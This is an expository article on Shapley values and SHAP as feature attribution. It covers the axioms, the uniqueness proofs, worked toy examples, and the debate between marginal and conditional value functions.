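# Shapley values as feature attribution: the axioms of SHAP, faithfulness to the model, and agreement with human perception

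## Dividing a prediction among its inputs

The Shapley value is a rule from game theory for dividing a jointly produced gain among the people who produced it. Since about 2010, machine-learning researchers have also used it to divide a single prediction of a model among the parts of the input, called features. A feature can be a column in a table, a word in a sentence, or a pixel or region in an image. A feature attribution is the resulting list of numbers, which gives each feature's contribution to that prediction. Most people now learn of the method through SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a framework and software package from 2017.

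*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, states the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses a Titanic passenger as its opening example. The classifier's estimate of the chance of survival is 32% for a passenger in general and 67% for this one, an adult woman travelling third class. The attribution divides the difference among her features. Her sex raised the estimate, her class lowered it, and her being an adult lowered it slightly. This explains the model's estimate for one woman, but it doesn't show what the model does with other passengers and is not evidence of what caused anyone to survive.

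The Titanic example is easy because its classifier, a naive Bayes model, treats the features as independent once the outcome is fixed, so the logarithm of the model's equation shows each feature's share directly. In most models, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so it is not obvious how much each feature contributed. Game theorists had already worked on a similar problem.

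### Cooperative games and the Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set *N* of *n* players and a value function *v*, which assigns a number to every subset of the players, called a coalition. The empty coalition gets zero. In economics, *v*(*S*) is the amount that the members of *S* can secure on their own, whatever the other players do. All the players together produce *v*(*N*), and the problem is to divide that amount among them.

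An obvious thing to look at is a player's marginal contribution, the change in the value function when the player joins a coalition: *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*). The trouble is that a player has many of these, one for each coalition that he or she might join, and they can differ widely. Lloyd Shapley's solution was to average them. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, picture players who enter a room one at a time, in random order. Each receives whatever she adds to the group already inside, and her Shapley value is the payment she can expect. Written out over all *n*! orders π, with $P_i^{\pi}$ for the players who come before *i*, this is

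$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\Big(v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big)$$

Many orders put the same people in the room before *i* arrives. If those people form the set *S*, they could have come in |*S*|! different orders, and the players still outside can follow in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orders. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the subset form, which is the one that most papers on SHAP print:

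$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big(v\big(S\cup\{i\}\big)-v(S)\Big)$$

Datta and colleagues explain the fraction as the probability of drawing a given coalition in two steps. The first step picks a coalition size between 0 and *n* − 1, each equally likely, and the second picks a coalition of that size at random from the other players. Every size therefore has the same total weight, and a coalition weighs more when fewer others share its size. In a game with ten players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while each coalition of four has a weight of 1/1,260.

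A game from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, is small enough to work by hand. Three men answer a set of questions. A gets 5 right, B gets 4 and C gets none, and the group earns one dollar for each point of the highest score, so $5 in all. The value of any coalition is the best score among its members. There are six orders in which the men can arrive:

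| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **3** | **2** | **0** |

Each row adds up to 5 because the men's contributions together take the group from nothing to the full prize, so the averages also add up to 5. The subset form gives the same answer for A. He adds 5 when he enters an empty room (weight 1/3), 5 when he joins C alone (weight 1/6), 1 when he joins B alone (weight 1/6), and 1 when he joins B and C together (weight 1/3). His weighted total is 5/3 + 5/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 3.

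The split of 3, 2 and 0 can also be explained more quickly. Either A or B could have earned the first four dollars alone, so they share those equally, and only A could have earned the fifth, so A keeps it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove a general version of this. Each group of players has an interaction term, which is the amount by which the group's value exceeds or falls short of what its smaller subgroups already account for. If the members of each group share its term equally, each player's total is his Shapley value. Here A alone is worth 5 and B alone 4, but together they are worth 5 instead of 9, so their interaction term is −4. Each takes half of it, which leaves A with 5 − 2 = 3 and B with 4 − 2 = 2.

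Interactions can also be positive. In one of Shapley's examples, each player owns a single glove, which is worth nothing by itself, but a matched pair sells for a dollar. Suppose one player has a left glove and two others each have a right glove. The owner of the left glove completes a pair unless she arrives first, so her value is 2/3. Each owner of a right glove completes a pair only by arriving second, directly after her, which happens in one of the six orders, so each has a value of 1/6. The left glove gets most of the credit because it is scarce.

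### Turning a model into a game

To explain a prediction with Shapley values, we treat the features as players in a game and the prediction as the payoff. The value of a coalition of features is the model's expected output when only those features are known. This value equals the prediction *f*(*x*) when every feature of the input *x* is known (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*). When none are known, it is the model's expected output, often called the base value.

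Strictly, the empty coalition of a game should be worth zero, and a base value seldom is. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore subtract it from the value of every coalition. The subtraction cancels out of each marginal contribution and leaves the attribution unchanged, but it makes plain what the features are dividing: the distance between the base value and the prediction. With φ₀ for the base value,

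$$f(x)=\phi_0+\phi_1+\phi_2+\dots+\phi_n$$

Few models accept an input with missing features, so the absent features have to be replaced with something. The replacement method determines the value function, and changing it changes the attributions, sometimes a great deal. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use a simple method: they average the model's output over every combination of values the absent features could take, weighting each combination equally.

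A simpler approach, roughly the one earlier general-purpose methods took, is to remove one feature at a time and see how far the output moves. Štrumbelj and Kononenko show how this fails with the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one of its two inputs is 1. If either input is hidden, the other still guarantees that the answer is 1. The one-at-a-time method therefore gives both inputs zero importance, even though they alone determine the answer. The Shapley calculation also includes the case where both inputs are hidden. Three of the four possible pairs of inputs make the expression true, so the base value is 3/4. Revealing either input raises it to 1, and revealing the other then adds nothing. Each input gets half of the 1/4 increase, or 1/8.

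The example of the three men's prize shows the same defect. The group still earns $5 without B and earns $4 without A, so removing the men one at a time accounts for only $1 of the $5. This also happens with real data. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and examined 19,537 individuals. For more than half of them, no single feature influenced the outcome when changed alone.

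The analyst also decides what counts as a player. In a table, the columns are the natural choice, but an image can be divided in several ways. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) lists superpixels (small clusters of similar neighbouring pixels), square patches, candidate objects and the outlines of meaningful regions. Using fewer, larger players also reduces the computation, because each added player doubles the number of coalitions. Three players form 8 coalitions and twenty form more than a million, so software nearly always estimates Shapley values instead of computing them exactly.

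### From Shapley to SHAP

*A value for n-person games* (Shapley, 1953) addressed a problem in game theory. The theory assumed that players could put a value on every prospect before them, including having to play another game. Without a way to value games, it could handle only fairly simple situations. Shapley derived his value from three axioms (the next section covers the modern versions), assuming that players can transfer utility among themselves and that the value function adequately describes the game. The second assumption is open to question when the method is applied to a model, because somebody has to convert the model into a game first.

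Statisticians arrived at the same averaging while trying to measure how much each predictor in a linear regression contributes to the variance the regression explains. When predictors correlate, the answer depends on the order in which they enter the equation. According to *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007), Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed in 1980 to average over all the orders, with a rather ad hoc justification. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, reinvented the procedure as an application of the Shapley value. Their players are the predictors and their payoff is the fit of the whole regression, so the result ranks predictors across a data set but does not explain any single case.

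Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the method to single predictions. Their 2009 version retrained the classifier for every subset of features. The 2010 version works for any type of classifier without retraining it, and uses random sampling in place of the full calculation. Datta and colleagues, writing in 2016, were concerned with accountability and wanted reports that would show a rejected applicant or a regulator which inputs had driven a decision. Their Quantitative Input Influence covers individual cases, outcomes for groups, and disparities between groups.

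The idea of explaining a prediction with Shapley values was at least seven years old when Lundberg and Lee published SHAP in 2017. They added a common framework, which *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* had sketched in 2016. They defined a class of additive methods, which explain a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature present, and showed that six existing methods belong to it. Three were the Shapley methods for regression, for single predictions and for input influence. The others were LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one input, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee argued that, within this class, only Shapley values have a certain set of desirable properties. They also supplied faster ways to estimate Shapley values.

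### Two standards for judging an attribution

People judge attributions by two standards. Faithfulness is how accurately an attribution reflects what the model does. Agreement with human perception is how closely it matches the parts of the input that people find important. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make a similar distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, but their definition of plausibility is broader and covers anything that makes an explanation convincing.

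Researchers usually measure faithfulness by experimenting on the model, for instance by deleting the features with the highest attributions and recording how far the output falls. There is no single accepted measure, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that several current ones can rank the same pair of explanations differently. Measuring agreement with human perception requires data from people. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), for example, scores SHAP attributions for text by their overlap with the words that human annotators marked as reasons.

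An example from Datta and colleagues shows how faithfulness to the model can conflict with agreement with human perception. A removal company uses a classifier to help choose its staff. The inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which correlate strongly, and the classifier approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, the number approved does not change. Randomizing lifting ability instead raises approvals of women by 20%. The classifier is using lifting ability and ignoring gender, so a faithful attribution assigns gender zero, provided its value function breaks the correlation between the two inputs, as theirs does. Someone who saw only the list of rejected applicants might well have pointed to gender. An attribution that assigned influence to gender would agree with that person but be wrong about the classifier.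 The error could matter in court, since an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many authors confuse faithfulness to the model with agreement with human judgement, and they cite the SHAP paper as an example. Lundberg and Lee had tested their method by asking people to divide the three men's prize money, on the assumption that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness at all, because people who understood the model would not need the explanation. That seems too strong for the prize money test, because the participants knew the payment rule, which was the entire model, and so could judge how much each score had mattered to it. People who mark the important parts of a photograph don't have this knowledge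 of the network that classifies it.

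## Why the axioms single out one division of credit

Lundberg and Lee supported Shapley values with a theorem as well as the prize-money experiment. The theorem shows that only one method of dividing credit satisfies a few rules, called axioms, that sound hard to reject. Axioms are appealing partly because no experiment is needed to check them. Sarpong and Commey point out that when a method satisfies an axiom, this can be proved mathematically and holds for any model or data. They add that when two methods disagree about a prediction, asking which one is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

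### Four axioms

Shapley's 1953 paper had three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics lists in its entry *Shapley value*. Later authors usually split the first of them in two. In the form given by Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, an allocation rule, which turns any game *v* into a payoff $\phi_i(v)$ for each player *i*, should satisfy:

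- Efficiency: the payoffs add up to *v*(*N*).
- Symmetry: if *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) for every coalition *S* that contains neither *i* nor *j*, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$.
- Dummy (or null player): if *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S*) for every coalition *S* without *i*, then $\phi_i(v)=0$.
- Additivity: $\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w)$, where *v* + *w* is the game that pays every coalition the sum of what it gets in *v* and in *w*.

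Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. If an applicant's credit score is 12 points below the average, the attributions sum to −12. Symmetry means that two features with the same effect in every coalition get the same number, whatever their names or their order in the table. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that never changes a coalition's value gets zero, as gender did in the removal company's classifier. This axiom applies to the game rather than the model's formula, so a feature that the model ignores can still change a coalition's value if the value function uses it to guess the absent features.

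Additivity means that if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two models. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so each feature's attribution for the forest is the average of its attributions for the trees.

### The proof of uniqueness

Most games contain no dummies and no interchangeable players, so the axioms about such players do not settle these games directly. The proof therefore builds every game out of simple ones, called unanimity games. For a coalition *T*, the unanimity game $u_T$ assigns 1 to any coalition that contains all of *T* and 0 to any other.

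Suppose the safe holds *c* dollars, so that the game is $c\,u_T$. Players outside *T* never change the payoff, so the dummy axiom gives them nothing. Any two members of *T* are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts. Efficiency requires the amounts to add up to *c*, so each keyholder must receive *c*/|*T*|.

Next, we write an arbitrary game *v* as a sum of safes, working up from the smallest coalitions. A single player's safe contains whatever that player is worth alone. For a larger coalition *T*, the amount is its value minus the contents of all the safes that its smaller subgroups can already open:

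$$c_T = v(T)-\sum_{R\subsetneq T,\;R\neq\varnothing} c_R$$

This is the interaction term that Štrumbelj and Kononenko divide equally. A coalition *S* can open every safe whose keyholders all belong to *S*, and by construction the contents add up to *v*(*S*). So *v* is the sum of the games $c_T u_T$. There is one safe for each of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions, and we had no choice about what to put in any of them. (An amount can be negative, in which case the keyholders share a debt.)

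Additivity now lets us add up what each player receives from the separate safes:

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

At most one rule can therefore satisfy all four axioms, and the average over arrival orders does. In each order the contributions add up to *v*(*N*), and a dummy contributes nothing. Swapping two interchangeable players in an order swaps their contributions, and a player's marginal contribution in a sum of games is the sum of its marginal contributions in the separate games. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, finds it surprising that the axioms lead to an average of marginal contributions, since none of them, except possibly the dummy axiom, suggests marginal contributions.

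### The sickness score

Lundberg and Lee used a toy medical model in another of their experiments with people. Its sickness score is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. The task is to explain the score of 2.

Fever alone is worth 5, and so is cough. Together they are worth 2, so their joint effect is 2 − 5 − 5 = −8. Each symptom keeps its own 5 and takes half of the −8, which leaves 1. Averaging over the two arrival orders gives the same result, since each symptom adds 5 when it arrives first and subtracts 3 when it arrives second, for an average of (5 − 3)/2 = 1.

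The attribution is correct by the axioms, but it is easy to misread. Curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5, yet a reader could take the two positive numbers to mean that each symptom makes the patient a little sicker and that curing the cough would lower the score to 1. A reader who sees only "fever 1, cough 1" can't tell this model from one that adds one point for each symptom, or from one that gives two points to patients with both symptoms and none to anyone else.

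*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of loss to the linearity of the Shapley value. Subtracting the one-point-per-symptom model from the sickness score leaves a game worth 4 with exactly one symptom and 0 with both or neither. Both symptoms have a Shapley value of zero in this game, although they alone determine the score. Games in which every player's value is zero form the null space of the Shapley value, and adding any of them to a model's game leaves the attribution unchanged. With ten features, a game has 1,023 free values and an attribution has ten, so the null space has 1,013 dimensions.

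The two symptoms are interchangeable and the total is 2, so efficiency and symmetry are enough to give each symptom a credit of 1, without additivity. Someone who would divide the score this way does not necessarily prefer the Shapley value to other symmetric rules.

### Young's theorem and SHAP's three properties

Economists have long regarded additivity as unlike the other axioms. Serrano calls it "simply a mathematical property to justify simplicity in the computation". In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) showed that strong monotonicity can replace both additivity and the dummy axiom, a result he published in a journal in 1985. Strong monotonicity requires that if a player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in game *v* as in game *w*, the player's payoff is also at least as large in *v*. The Shapley value is the only efficient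 and symmetric rule with this property.

Strong monotonicity implies that a player who makes the same marginal contributions in two games must get the same payoff in both, and the uniqueness argument relies mainly on this consequence. In the game where every coalition is worth zero, efficiency and symmetry give every player zero. A dummy in any other game makes the same marginal contributions as it would in the zero game, namely none, so its payoff must also be zero. The dummy axiom therefore follows from the other axioms and doesn't have to be assumed.

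The rest of the proof goes by induction on the number of non-empty safes. Suppose the rule agrees with the Shapley value for every game with at most *k* of them, and take a game with *k* + 1. If some safe does not need a certain player's key, we can remove that safe without changing any of the player's marginal contributions. The player's payoff is therefore the same as in a game with *k* safes, where it equals the Shapley value. Any players whose keys are needed for every safe are interchangeable, so they divide what is left equally, as they do under the Shapley value. Young's own version counts the terms differently, because he considers only games in which separate coalitions never lose by merging. He remarks that giving equal amounts for equal marginal contributions "seems only slightly stronger than the dummy axiom itself".

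The theorem in the SHAP paper builds on Young's. Lundberg and Lee ask for three properties:

| SHAP property | What it requires | Classical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | The base value and the attributions add up to the model's output | Efficiency |
| Missingness | A feature that is missing from the input being explained gets zero | None |
| Consistency | If the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, its attribution doesn't fall | Young's strong monotonicity |

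Missingness, which is easy to confuse with the dummy axiom, is more of a bookkeeping rule that gives zero credit to features missing from the input. If a method for text keeps a slot for every word in the vocabulary, for example, the words that don't occur in the sentence get zero. The property has no effect when every feature has a value. Lundberg and Lee need it to extend the game-theoretic proofs to their class of additive methods.

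Symmetry is absent from the table because Lundberg and Lee consider it redundant in their setting, but it can't be redundant given the three properties as they state them. Suppose a method always adds the features in alphabetical order and credits each with its marginal contribution. Its attributions have the required sum, missing features get zero, and a feature's credit never falls when all its contributions rise. Yet it explains the sickness score by giving 5 to the cough and −3 to the fever. Adding symmetry, as Young's theorem does, makes the Shapley value the only solution.

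### What LIME and DeepLIFT break

Lundberg and Lee use the theorem to argue against rival methods. If an additive method hides features in the same way but produces different numbers, it must violate at least one of the properties. They apply this argument to LIME and DeepLIFT.

To fit its linear model, LIME switches features on and off, gives more weight to versions of the input that are closer to the original, and penalizes complicated fits. Its designers chose the weights and the penalty by rule of thumb, and the fitted model need not match the original prediction exactly. In the sickness score example, suppose the weight halves each time a symptom is removed and there is no penalty. The best-fitting linear model then has a base value of about 3.6 and gives each symptom −1/3. For the patient with both symptoms, it predicts about 2.9 when the true score is 2, so local accuracy fails. However,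 the negative sign correctly reflects that removing either symptom alone raises this patient's score, which the Shapley values of +1 don't show.

DeepLIFT's attributions are designed to add up to the change in output from a reference input, so it satisfies local accuracy. It also satisfies missingness. Lundberg and Lee therefore conclude that the original version violates consistency wherever its attributions differ from the Shapley values, though given the gap in their theorem, it could violate symmetry instead. They attribute this to the way DeepLIFT replaces the nonlinear parts of a network with linear approximations chosen by rule of thumb. The maximum function is one such part, and it is also the payment rule in the story of the three men's prize. A later version of DeepLIFT came closer to Shapley values.

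### Does an explanation need to be fair?

Shapley wrote his axioms for players who share a payoff. Partners who contribute equally should be paid equally because anything else would be unfair to one of them, but a model's features can't be treated unfairly. When the payoff is a prediction, the axioms therefore need a different justification, which has to come from what readers want to know. According to *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), the meaning of Shapley values as measures of feature importance remains ambiguous despite the axioms.

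Kumar and colleagues argue that people explain things by picking out the one contrast that matters, rather than by dividing credit. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, beetles of one species grow unusually long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. To explain why a beetle with both mutations has longer wings than one without the condition, people prefer to cite the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider this fundamentally at odds with splitting the outcome among all three causes.

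The conflict is milder than they suggest. If we score a set of causes 1 when it is enough to produce long wings and 0 otherwise, we get the glove game again, with temperature as the scarce left glove. Temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. The Shapley value puts the preferred cause well ahead, but still gives some credit to mutations that a person would leave out.

Kumar and colleagues also criticize additivity, saying that the sum of two games is "not especially meaningful". They quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, which describes the axiom as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". But they also show that in a linear model with independent features and coefficients β, the axiom leads to the attribution $\beta_i(x_i-E[X_i])$. This is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is what most people would expect.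 Without additivity, we could give dummies nothing and divide the total equally among all the other features. In the prize game, A and B would then get $2.50 each, even though A scored higher. In a linear model, every feature with any effect would get the same attribution.

They object that Shapley values can be just as uninformative when the model isn't additive. Take a model that multiplies its inputs, where the features are independent and average zero. If even one factor is unknown, the expected product is zero, so only the full set of features has any value and they all share the prediction equally. With inputs of 10, 1 and 0.5, the model outputs 5, and each feature receives 5/3 despite the difference in size. This is a fair objection to the attribution, but the additivity axiom doesn't cause the equal split. The features are interchangeable in this game, so any efficient and symmetric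 rule would give the same answer. We lost the sizes of the factors when we turned the model into a game, before applying any axiom.

Defenders of the Shapley value don't have to assume additivity if they accept Young's strong monotonicity. Basteck and Huettner agree that additivity has less normative appeal than the other axioms. They keep efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but replace additivity with two conditions on manipulation. A group of players must not gain by shifting value among its own subgroups while its joint value and all outsiders' contributions stay the same. It must also not gain by lowering its own value while all other coalitions keep theirs. For any number of players except two, only the Shapley value satisfies all five requirements.

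People who build models may try to manipulate how credit is divided among features. Basteck and Huettner imagine a pharmaceutical company that wants its treatments to look important in a model of patients' health. Under their first condition, the company cannot raise the treatments' combined share by re-engineering the features in a way that only moves explanatory value from one treatment to another. But if the shift also affects what other features contribute, the combined share can rise. The only efficient and symmetric rule that prevents this as well gives every feature an equal share. The theorem takes the list of features as given, so it doesn't cover a company that splits one treatment column into several.

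Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that the axioms determine the value of a game *v* even when we apply them only to games made by adding and subtracting subgames of *v*, which are copies of *v* with some players left out. This answers the objection that a user with one model and one prediction has no second game to add, because the subgames all come from that model. The user still has to accept that sums and differences of them mean something.

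Additivity describes how many popular models make their predictions, since forests average their trees and boosted models add theirs. This holds provided that the explanation uses the scale on which the model adds. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows that each SHAP value for a decision tree is a weighted sum of the outputs stored in its leaves, with weights that don't depend on those outputs. The paper uses this to calculate how far an attribution could move if a few more training examples landed in the leaves. Linearity also guarantees stability. *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the outputs of two models never differ by more than ε on the data, their attributions for the same input differ by at most 2ε. These results make additivity useful to the analyst,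 but they don't show that every good explanation must have it.

### Dropping an axiom

The beetle shows what each axiom rules out. Add a fourth feature, shell colour, that has no effect on the wings:

| Rule | Axiom it breaks | Temperature | Mutation 1 | Mutation 2 | Colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | None | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| Banzhaf value | Efficiency | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 5/4 |
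| Features join in the order shown | Symmetry | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal shares for all | Dummy | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Equal shares for all but dummies | Additivity | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Some of these departures are useful. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2019 proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat to relax symmetry by averaging only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. An analyst who knows that one feature determines another can then credit the cause with the influence of both. Biccari and colleagues show that, for a model with several outputs, the four axioms force a separate explanation for each output, so a joint explanation requires giving up an axiom. They work with a medical model that predicts a person's age, sex and metabolic risk together.

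Li and colleagues drop linearity and keep the other axioms they consider necessary. Each of their rules chooses the attribution that best approximates the whole game, but the rules define "best" differently. Li and colleagues report promising results compared with variants of the Shapley value that relax only efficiency, on a test that adds features in order of rank and tracks the output. A nonlinear rule still describes a game with only *n* numbers, so it will also give some very different models the same attribution.

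The best-known alternative is the Banzhaf value, which gives up efficiency and keeps the other three axioms. It is a plain average of a player's marginal contributions, with the same weight for every coalition:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\Big(v\big(S\cup\{i\}\big)-v(S)\Big)$$

Under the Banzhaf value, each keyholder in *T* receives $c_T/2^{|T|-1}$ instead of the Shapley value's $c_T/|T|$. The two fractions are equal for one or two keyholders, so both values give the same answers for the sickness score (1 and 1) and the prize money (3, 2 and 0). They differ when three or more features interact. For the beetle, the Banzhaf shares add up to more than the outcome. If the multiplying model had ten inputs, each would get 1/512 of the prediction, and together they would get less than 2% of it.

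This matters less to a reader who only wants to know which features rank highest. Zhu and colleagues note that the Banzhaf value often ranks features much as the Shapley value does, and that it is convenient to compute for trees. But it doesn't suit the applicant who wants to know where the 12 missing points went. Scaling the values to the right total would restore efficiency but break additivity, because the scaling factor changes from game to game.

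## What it means for a feature to be absent

The axioms determine a unique way to divide the value of a game, but not which of many possible games should represent a prediction. *Beyond Shapley Values* points out that no rule for dividing credit can correct a poorly chosen value function. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) compared the games earlier researchers had chosen and found that they lead to very different attributions. In their view, this makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a reason to trust any one of these attributions.

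### Three value functions

Suppose a bank's model uses age and income, and we want the value of the coalition that contains only age for an applicant who is 22. The model still needs an income as input. We could use the income of a fixed reference person, of a random applicant, or of a random applicant who is also 22. These choices define the three standard value functions. In the formulas, $x_S$ stands for the input's values for the present features, and $\bar S$ for the set of absent features.

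The single-baseline version takes the absent features from one reference input $x'$:

$$v(S)=f(x_S,\,x'_{\bar S})$$

The marginal version averages over the values that the absent features take in the data, without regard to the present ones:

$$v(S)=E\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

The conditional version averages only over cases that match the input on the present features:

$$v(S)=E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

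Many authors call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the part of the input space in which real data lie. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an ongoing debate about when to use each version.

If we explain a prediction using each input in the data set as the baseline and average the results, we get the marginal attribution. A single baseline gives the analyst more control, because a feature whose value equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest comparing a rejected loan applicant with a reference person of the same age, so that all the attribution goes to things the applicant could change.

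The marginal and conditional versions agree when the features are independent, as Sarpong and Commey note, but in general they differ.

### A feature and its copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a simple example. A model takes two inputs and outputs the first, so $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. We want to explain the output at (1, 1).

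| Features known | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional games differ only in the third row, where we know that $x_2$ is 1. In the marginal game, we draw $x_1$ from the whole data set, so the expected output is still 1/2. Feature $x_1$ therefore adds 1/2 whenever it joins and $x_2$ adds nothing, which gives attributions of 0.5 and 0. In the conditional game, we draw $x_1$ only from cases in which $x_2$ is 1, so $x_1$ must also be 1 and the expected output is 1. Whichever feature joins first therefore adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature an attribution of 0.25.

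The conditional version thus credits a feature that the model doesn't use. The dummy axiom still holds because it applies to the game, where adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition raises the value from 1/2 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi want the axiom to hold for the model, so they define a dummy as a feature for which changing it never changes the model's output if the other features stay fixed. Under that definition, the marginal and single-baseline versions satisfy the axiom, but the conditional version does not.

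They also report that the conditional version violates additivity, but their example depends on changing which features count as players. They explain a model that uses only $x$ with $x$ as the only player, a model that uses only $y$ with $y$ as the only player, and the sum of the two models with both. If both features are players in all three cases, the conditional attributions do add up.

### The case for being true to the model

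*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gave the dispute its usual name. People who want attributions to be true to the model favour the marginal version, and Janzing and colleagues make the most careful argument for it. They distinguish the real features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. A person's age may affect her income, but an analyst can change the number in the age field without changing the one in the income field, because the algorithm's inputs affect its output and not each other. To find out what one input does, they argue, we should set it by hand and let the others vary as they usually do, as the marginal version does. The conditional version mixes an input's effect with the information its value gives about the other inputs.

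A conditional attribution for the removal company's classifier would give gender some of the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that such an attribution could lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that a model was sensitive to a feature its designers had excluded.

Chen and colleagues observed the effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input. When they added it as a player, the marginal version gave it zero importance, while the conditional version gave it some importance and reduced that of the other features.

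They also tested which version would be more useful to loan applicants. Using records from a peer-to-peer lender, they trained a logistic regression to predict default. They then ranked each applicant's features by attribution and, in that order, replaced up to ten of them with their average values. Predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was more or less guaranteed because the model's log odds are a linear function of the features, so a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the amount by which the log odds fall when that feature is set to its average. The experiment confirms that marginal attributions describe the effect of editing the model's inputs, which is the purpose their supporters claim for them.

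A more practical objection to the conditional version is that the data rarely contain enough matching cases. Suppose no one else in the data has the same age, income or blood pressure as the person whose prediction we are explaining. Any one of these values then matches only that person, so the first feature to join gets all the credit. Averaged over the orders, every feature gets the same share, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi showed this with data on 442 diabetes patients and a linear model that used three of ten features. The conditional version also gave credit to the seven unused features, and after the researchers added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten got identical attributions. Counting near matches helps, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be. A good statistical model of the features could avoid this problem, which comes from estimating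 the conditional version directly from the data.

### The case for being true to the data

The copied feature can also support the conditional version. Three models that output $x_1$, $x_2$, and the average of the two agree on every input that can occur, because the features are always equal. At (1, 1), the marginal version gives the two features 0.5 and 0 for the first model, 0 and 0.5 for the second, and 0.25 each for the third. The conditional version gives them 0.25 each for all three models.

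Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, think such models should be treated alike, as they are in the conditional version. When features are related, many formulas can produce the same behaviour, and a formula without gender as an input may still reconstruct it from other inputs. On their view, an explanation should reflect how much the model depends on the information in a feature, whichever column supplies it. This can help an auditor looking for indirect discrimination, although Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also reveal substitutes for a sensitive feature.

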